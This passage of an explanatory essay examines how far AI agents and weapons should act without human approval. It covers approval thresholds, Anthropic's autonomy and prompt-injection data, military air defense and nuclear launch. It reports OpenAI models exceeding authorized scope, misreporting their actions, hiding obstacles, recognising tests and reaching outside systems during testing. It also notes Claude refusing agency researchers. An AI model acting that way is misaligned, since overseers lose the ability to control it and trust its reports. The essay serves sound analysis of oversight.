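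Nobody knows that probability in advance, so the software gives each case a score, s, as an estimate. It asks for help whenever the score reaches a threshold, λ. It also asks in a small random share of the cases below the threshold, because otherwise it would never find out whether it was missing anything. After each request, it compares the results with and without help and adjusts the threshold:

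new λ = λ − η × (g / p) × [(1 − p) × 1(s < λ) − α]

Here g is 1 if the help improved the result and 0 if it didn't, p is the probability with which the software asked, α is the missed-support error the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. 1(s < λ) is 1 when the score s is below the threshold λ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the user tolerates the agent missing 5% of the cases where asking would be useful, and the agent asks at random in 10% of low-scoring cases. If one of those random requests is useful, the threshold drops by 8.5η, so the agent will ask more often. If a request in a high-scoring case is useful, the threshold rises by only 0.05η. One useful random request therefore offsets 170 useful high-scoring ones. This is reasonable because each useful random request stands for about nine similar cases in which the agent went ahead alone. The adjustments balance when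 the agent misses 5% of the cases where asking would be useful.

The guarantee doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones, which is an advantage in an open setting. Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics. It led to far fewer requests for help than leaving the decision to a language model, with a similar or lower rate of cases where help was needed but not requested.

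But the method treats all misses alike. If help would have mattered in 1,000 cases, a 5% limit allows 50 misses, and all 50 could be payments. A company could set a separate limit for each kind of action, perhaps 20% for edits and 0.1% for payments. To show with 95% confidence that the agent was meeting the payment limit, it would need about 3,000 payments where help would have mattered, with no misses. Any miss while collecting these cases would also be a real loss. For rare and expensive actions, requiring approval every time is simpler.

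### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much people let agents do on their own, using millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

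Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Part of the increase in interruptions comes from users approving fewer actions individually, since someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. Like a halt at Knight Capital, an interruption helps when damage builds up gradually, but it can't undo a completed action such as sending an email.

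To estimate how risky the agents' work was, Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its technology. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, if an agent took 1,000 actions a day, a person who had to approve only the irreversible ones would get eight requests a day instead of 1,000.

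The estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible is uncertain, and it is probably low for the work agents will do next. Claude judged each action without seeing the rest of the sequence, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their files and can undo many changes. Agents in sales or finance send more messages and move more money, which is often harder to undo.

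People also supervised harder tasks less. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds, and the harder tasks may come from more experienced users.

Anthropic argues that people grant its agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. If that is right, a lack of evidence about the agent or reluctance to rely on it limited how much autonomy these users gave it. However, the user base was changing, users may have attempted bigger tasks, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic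 also sells Claude Code, so it benefits if people decide to give the agent more autonomy.

### Are approval requests worth the trouble?

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that it no longer asks most individual subscribers and small teams to approve each action. Software now reviews the actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The company argues that frequent requests provide little safety, because people approve 97% of them, apparently often without reading them.

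A high approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas the reviewers in Wang and Rachev's model do not tire.

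Requiring human approval on top of the automated check would hardly have helped. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate.

Whether such a small improvement is worth paying for depends on the cost of an error. Suppose again that the agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong and a human check costs $1, but that the reviewer catches errors only as often as the testers did. For a $20,000 payment with no other protection, the check prevents an average loss of $2.72, so it is worthwhile. If the automated check is already in place, adding a human check prevents only about 11 cents more. For the deletion without a backup, adding a human check to the automated one still prevents about $2.85. These figures assume that people and software detect wrong payments as well as they detected the dangerous commands, but they fit the company's advice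 to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

The experiment probably makes people look more careless than they are, because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they pay attention when they have something substantial to judge. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically checked ones, but it looked only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

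Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he objects that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads.

Agents also face deliberate attacks through prompt injection. In tests by an outside firm, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the automated check on. Those attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. If the repetitions add little information, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the share of such scenarios that would succeed. The firm also designed its attacks against an older model, whereas a real attacker could practice on the current one.

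The argument against constant approval is therefore strong for the low-stakes, reversible actions that make up most of an agent's work, but it doesn't justify removing people from decisions about the few actions that nobody can undo. Fewer requests may help people concentrate on those decisions. But the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so each request also has to make clear what the action will do and whom it will affect.

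### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

All of these arrangements assume that an agent stays within its permissions and accurately reports what it did. OpenAI planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had abandoned the release after internal tests, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Most of what is publicly known comes from that report and from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

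Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, it sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The press reports give no rates for these faults.

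False reports make other errors more harmful by delaying their discovery, and they also undermine users' checks. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took, as when it listed a click on 4 July but selected 9 July. Users could find that mistake by looking at the screen, but they would have approved the wrong date if they had only the agent's account.

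Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying in scope. An agent that gives up at every obstacle is of little use, but an obstacle may be a limit that somebody set on purpose. Persistence does little harm when the agent is searching for a file, but much more when it lacks permission to make a payment and looks for another way to pay.

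The harm expected from crossing such limits had also grown. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that models being tested had gained access to outside organizations' systems. After that, a company could less easily treat an agent that exceeded its instructions as a nuisance for one user, because it also had to consider harm to people who had never used the product.

A stricter standard alone doesn't explain the decision, because OpenAI had begun releasing the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks earlier under much the same laws and public scrutiny. The main difference was that the newer model behaved worse. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model. If OpenAI had lacked only evidence, the natural next step would have been more testing. On the available facts, GPT-6.1 Astra was unreliable at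 staying in scope, not merely unproven. However, OpenAI's own staff ran the tests, and outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

It is unproven whether GPT-6 Astra reliably stays within its authorized scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than the earlier model to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint. The model's perfect score on OpenAI's test evidently didn't predict its behavior in those simulations.

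OpenAI warned that "evaluation awareness" limits what its results show. A model that recognizes a test may behave better there than in real use, so finding no failures is weaker evidence than the rule of three implies. A bad result is harder to dismiss. A model might take more liberties when it recognizes a simulation as harmless, but a company that relied on that explanation would be taking a large risk.

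OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after deciding to withhold GPT-6.1. That fits the view that GPT-6.1 itself had been the obstacle, since the law hadn't changed and there had been little time to build up a record. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems, which it had paused after a separate incident, and had cut off their internet access.

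The new model still had some of the reporting problem. OpenAI found that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acted as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, has a section on "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's summary of the results compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not the withheld model, so it doesn't show how much of the problem OpenAI fixed.

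GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra had. The blogger thezvi concludes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that future versions will always know when someone is testing them unless OpenAI changes course. If so, good test results will be weaker evidence with each release. OpenAI withheld one model after tests revealed a fault, then released another even though its good results were harder to interpret.

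## Weapons: errors when an opponent is trying to cause them

Someone who hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page usually wants money or data. In war, each side may spend years looking for ways to make the other's weapons miss or fire at the wrong target. Even so, armed forces have let machines decide when to fire since the 1980s, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles.

Two American air-defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, track aircraft and missiles by radar and can launch interceptors without a person's approval, although a person can halt the attack. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares them because the Army and the Navy used similar machines in very different ways.

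### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the soldiers believed they were under attack. On 2 April, another Patriot battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

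The British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded radio challenge from the battery, but the Tornado didn't, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also too broad, because it covered missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was flying nearby.

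The inquiry thought that if the crew had held fire, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. Auto GCAS also waits, to give pilots time to pull up by themselves. But a crew that waits while a real missile approaches may not survive, and these soldiers couldn't tell whether they were facing a missile or an aircraft.

Patriot crews relied heavily on the software. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and training emphasized routine drills over judgment. According to Kahn and colleagues, operators became biased toward "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to confirm the attack, and the operator confirmed it. If the person approving an attack knows only the software's conclusion,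 the approval provides almost no protection against the software's mistakes.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and blamed a series of human and machine failures. It criticized the radio identification equipment and the poor sharing of information about friendly aircraft. It also found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, which wasn't what the crews mostly faced. It recommended giving operators more control.

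The board's figures help explain why such a rare error mattered. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, and the batteries engaged all nine and destroyed at least eight. If those missiles were Patriot's only other targets, two of the 11 things it fired at were friendly aircraft. When there are thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, a tiny chance of misclassifying each flight can account for a large share of the shots.

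### Aegis and the crew's judgment

Aegis offers much the same levels of automation as Patriot, but its crews can turn on some functions separately.

| What the machine does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|
| Displays tracks for the crew to identify | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification | Separate settings for radio challenges, labeling and removing clutter |
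| Picks out threats for the crew to attack | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
| Attacks threats that meet set criteria unless someone stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

An Aegis crew can have the system challenge every aircraft in one area by radio while sailors still decide which ones are hostile. Kahn and colleagues write that several qualified sailors work on identifying a track and can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Navy training also warns them that the identification equipment may be faulty.

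Despite these precautions, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after takeoff, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending toward them. The airliner flew for about seven minutes, so the crew had more time than the soldiers who shot down the Tornado.

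The comparison shows that an organization's training, staffing and default settings affect whether a machine's output, right or wrong, influences the decision to fire. It also shows that human approval can fail in opposite ways, since the Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications and the Vincennes crew overlooked correct data. A useful check needs information that the machine doesn't have, for example from a radio call to another unit, and enough time to get it. The comparison doesn't establish whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, because the death tolls mostly reflect how many people were aboard and nobody has published how often each system's crews made the right decision in similar conditions.

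### What an opponent can do

Neither Iraq nor Iran tricked the Americans into these shootings, but a capable opponent could create similar confusion on purpose. A system's past results are a poor guide to how it will perform when someone is choosing inputs to make it fail. If software holds fire on anything that flies like an airliner, an opponent can send an armed drone along an airline route at an airliner's speed, broadcasting an airliner's radio code. Software that required more evidence before treating an aircraft as an airliner would catch more such drones but endanger more real airliners.

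An opponent can also gain from decisions that are technically correct. Suppose a $50,000 decoy draws two $4 million interceptors. A hundred decoys would cost $5 million and use up $800 million in interceptors, leaving the defender short when real missiles arrive. Every decoy was hostile, so an evaluation that counted only misidentified targets would show no errors.

Jamming creates a different problem for remotely operated weapons. If a drone needs approval before it attacks and the opponent jams the link, the drone has to follow an instruction its designers chose in advance. If that instruction is to return home, the opponent can defeat the drone just by jamming the link. This gives armies a reason to let the drone attack without approval when it loses the link, but then the opponent can remove human supervision by jamming, and nobody can stop a mistaken attack.

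There are few real engagements to learn from. Even if Patriot destroyed all nine Iraqi missiles in 2003, nine successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate was below about 28%. The next opponent will probably have different missiles and may have studied how Patriot dealt with the earlier ones.

Armies can collect much better evidence about false alarms, because friendly flights are plentiful. A new system would have to track about 61,500 of them without choosing to fire at any to show with 95% confidence that it is less likely to shoot at a friendly aircraft than Patriot was in 2003. An army could run this test near busy airports with the system's launchers disconnected. But peacetime pilots fly predictable routes with working radios, so the test would leave out many of the conditions that make wartime mistakes likely.

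An error can also cause harm beyond the people it kills. If an automated system shoots down another country's aircraft during a crisis, that country may retaliate before anyone realizes the attack was a mistake. If both sides have automated their responses, the exchange could escalate before either government finds out what started it. Unlike Knight Capital, which could switch off its own router, a government at war can't switch off its opponent's weapons.

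Hard limits are also less useful here than in trading. A commander could stop a battery from firing more than four missiles without fresh approval, which would limit the harm from a software fault. But an opponent who discovered the limit could send five missiles at once. The limit would have to be high enough for the largest attack the battery might need to stop by itself.

### When people are too slow

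Refusing to automate can also get people killed. A ship's radar may not detect a missile flying just above the waves until it is about 16 miles away, because the Earth's curvature hides it. The missile then arrives in about a minute and a half at 600 miles an hour, or 29 seconds at 2,000, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach it. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and the crew needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the crew can approve shots at only six of them in that time.

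On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a nearby barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and a small timing error in its software had grown until the system looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. A corrected version of the software reached Dhahran the next day.

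As with a spam filter, whether to fire at an uncertain target depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose a missile would kill 20 people if it got through, while shooting down a friendly jet would kill two. Firing causes fewer expected deaths than holding fire when the chance that the target is a missile is above 2/22, or about 9%. If the target could be an airliner carrying 290 people rather than a friendly jet, the threshold rises to 290/310, or about 94%.

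The same rule for unidentified aircraft can therefore be reasonable in closed airspace and disastrous near an airline route. A 1991 Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote told crews that if time was short and they couldn't get the correct radio response, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". People applying that rule would make much the same mistake as software programmed with it.

The same reasoning favors Patriot in 2003 over having no missile defense. It engaged nine missiles, and its errors killed three people. If those missiles would otherwise have killed more than three people, Patriot saved more lives than it took. A slower check might have saved the airmen too, but only if the crews had been able to tell which targets left time for one.

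Pentagon planners now apply the argument from speed to choosing battlefield targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text suggests that faster warfare and opponents' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

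The argument is much stronger for missile defense than for attacks on people or vehicles. Defenders can often recognize a missile by its speed and path, nobody is aboard it, and they may die if they hesitate. A truck may be carrying soldiers or a family, and a commander can often watch it for longer. But this distinction is less clear when the attacker is a small drone and jamming has cut off its target's communications. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. In September 2026, the Pentagon announced a new command to develop autonomous systems for the whole military.

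Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, has said he can see a future in which AI chooses what to hit. But he said people would first need confidence that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

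That wording doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander may exercise judgment in advance by deciding where a weapon will operate, for how long and against what kind of target. The weapon must stay within those limits or, if it can't, stop or request instructions. How much judgment is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation.

Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an opponent who takes countermeasures, and assess it again after significant changes. Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development begins and again before the military uses it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

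The directive doesn't require this senior review for some human-supervised weapons that defend a base or crewed ship against a sudden or massive attack, but they must still be tested. Patriot and Aegis perform this kind of task in their automatic modes. The exception makes sense because these weapons have the least time to respond, but the 2003 shootings show that supervision can do very little to prevent errors when the crew has a minute to act.

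The directive doesn't set a maximum error rate, so officials have to decide how much evidence is enough for each weapon. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people don't even agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A missile that picks out one ship from a group after a person fires it might count under one definition but not another, so the definition could determine whether it needs the additional review.

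On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. But the Pentagon may have changed the policy without saying so, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

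### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude model in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In the winter of 2025–26, the two sides failed to agree on new terms. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

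In March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that Anthropic claimed Claude "is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons" and insisted that the government agree not to use it that way. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the company must allow every use the Pentagon considers lawful, according to the Associated Press.

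The government went much further than ending the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

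Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the government had relied on two different laws. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued, but the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The final rulings split the same way. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic and called the administrative record supporting the government's actions "slim". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that she found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

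On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this second law as covering unreliable products even if the supplier means no harm. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

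The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require malicious intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", and that another judge worried the model was still unpredictable. The evidence against Anthropic had weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the company later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

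Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than its public advocacy. The majority also found that the department had skipped required procedures, but that this did not affect the outcome. The injunction in the California case remained in place.

The Pentagon then told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government asked the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026) expected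 the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Whether the model is ready, and who decides

The dispute combined a claim about Claude's reliability with a claim about who may restrict its use. A person could agree with Anthropic that Claude isn't ready to control weapons and still think the military should make that judgment, or think Claude is ready and still believe a company may refuse to sell it for killing people. Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely choose targets.

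Anthropic has the easier case on reliability. A supplier doesn't need a precise error rate to say that a product isn't ready for a task where errors kill people, because whoever wants to use it there has to provide the evidence that it is ready. Directive 3000.09 likewise requires realistic tests before a weapon enters service. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also got into outside organizations' systems during tests, which is a poor sign for machines that would have to stay within a commander's limits.

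Anthropic was concerned that Claude might attack the wrong target, whereas the Pentagon worried that it might refuse to help when soldiers needed it. The same model can pose both risks, and training it to refuse more often would reduce the first but increase the second. A commander who can't predict which requests the model will refuse has good reason not to depend on it.

On authority, the government can argue that voters and Congress can hold officials responsible for a war in a way they can't hold a company responsible. A model's abilities also change, and the department may not want to wait for a supplier to agree that a new version is good enough. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a company that supplies critical technology keeps control over its lawful military uses.

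Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, claimed on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to much of the defense industry. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his remarks. If Michael is right, the restrictions were much wider than most accounts of the dispute suggest, since those mention only autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

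Anthropic can reply that a lawful use isn't necessarily safe. The Pentagon can also rewrite its directive, as Trump has ordered it to do, so the current policy is a weaker guarantee than a contract term that both sides must agree to change. If the Pentagon dislikes the terms, it can buy from another company, which would meet its need for a cooperative supplier without barring its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

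In October, 17 former national security officials argued in a court filing that the ruling would discourage companies from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also thought the Pentagon had reached its conclusion before it had reasons for it, since Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it. Their warning about safeguards is plausible, though a company might instead add safeguards to the model and let the customer decide how to use it.

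The contract dispute stopped the Pentagon from using Claude, even for work unrelated to autonomous weapons. Freedom Bunker reports that the military had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks failed, so it evidently found them useful. But if the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself, as the department told Bloomberg, then Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons wasn't blocking any weapon already in use. Accepting the government's terms would have kept Claude available without showing that it was reliable enough to fire weapons by itself.

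### Nuclear launch

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve many more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar didn't confirm the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile exhaust.

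Petrov didn't control any missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But he used knowledge that the satellite system lacked about how a country would probably start a nuclear war. American warning computers had also produced false alarms, in 1979 when someone loaded a training exercise and in 1980 when a chip failed. The false alarms had different causes, so fixing one cause did little to prevent the next false alarm.

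Real attacks are so unlikely that most alarms, even from a good warning system, will be false. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of a real attack in any week is one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000. If the system always detects a real attack, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being genuine. An officer may therefore be right to doubt a warning from a system that is correct in 999 weeks out of 1,000.

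On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was useful because it publicly ruled out automatic launch, but neither country can easily inspect the other's command systems to confirm this. The statement also did not rule out using AI in warning systems or to advise leaders. Experts from both countries have since called for more agreement on military AI, including in nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times.

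In 2019, the American defense scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States develop an AI system that could detect an attack and direct a response according to decisions made in advance. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond. An opponent may be more tempted to attack if it thinks a surprise attack could kill the president before any order to retaliate, and a system that is certain to retaliate would remove that temptation.

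The Soviet Union built something similar, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". In most accounts, leaders could activate it in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it passed authority to launch to a small group of officers in a bunker, so people still made the final decision. Supporters also thought it protected against haste, because leaders who knew that retaliation would happen without them could wait to see whether a warning was real.

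That is a serious argument, but submarines offer much the same benefit. They are hard to find, so a country can absorb an attack and retaliate hours or days later, after checking that the attack happened. Such a country doesn't need the speed of an automatic system, which could also start a war if an opponent, a terrorist group or a software fault triggered a false alarm. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is more persuasive if new technology makes submarines easy to find, but even then, better protection for the submarines and their communications might be safer.

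If a false launch and a real attack would lead to equally terrible wars, automatic retaliation is worth having only if it prevents more attacks than it causes false launches. If it cut the chance of a nuclear attack from one in 10,000 a year to one in 12,000, a reduction of one in 60,000, it would have to launch by mistake less than once in 60,000 years. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 180,000 years without a false launch. Even then, nobody could measure how many attacks the system had deterred.

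Engineers could simulate those years in a laboratory and prove that the software follows its specification. But they would have to guess what a real attack looks like to the sensors and imagine every harmless event that might resemble one. The engineers who built the 1983 system hadn't anticipated the sunlight on the clouds. Butler and Finelli's exception for systems that rarely receive inputs doesn't apply, because a warning system watches the sky continuously. An opponent could also look for false signals that the simulations had left out.

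Nobody could therefore realistically collect enough evidence to justify letting a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself, at least in a country whose submarines can survive an attack. Human decisions aren't very reliable here either. Petrov later said he had been about 50% sure the alarm was false, and another officer might have passed the warning on. But people can wait and look for other evidence if their weapons will survive the wait. A president who has ten minutes to decide and sees only a computer's conclusion that missiles are coming would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.
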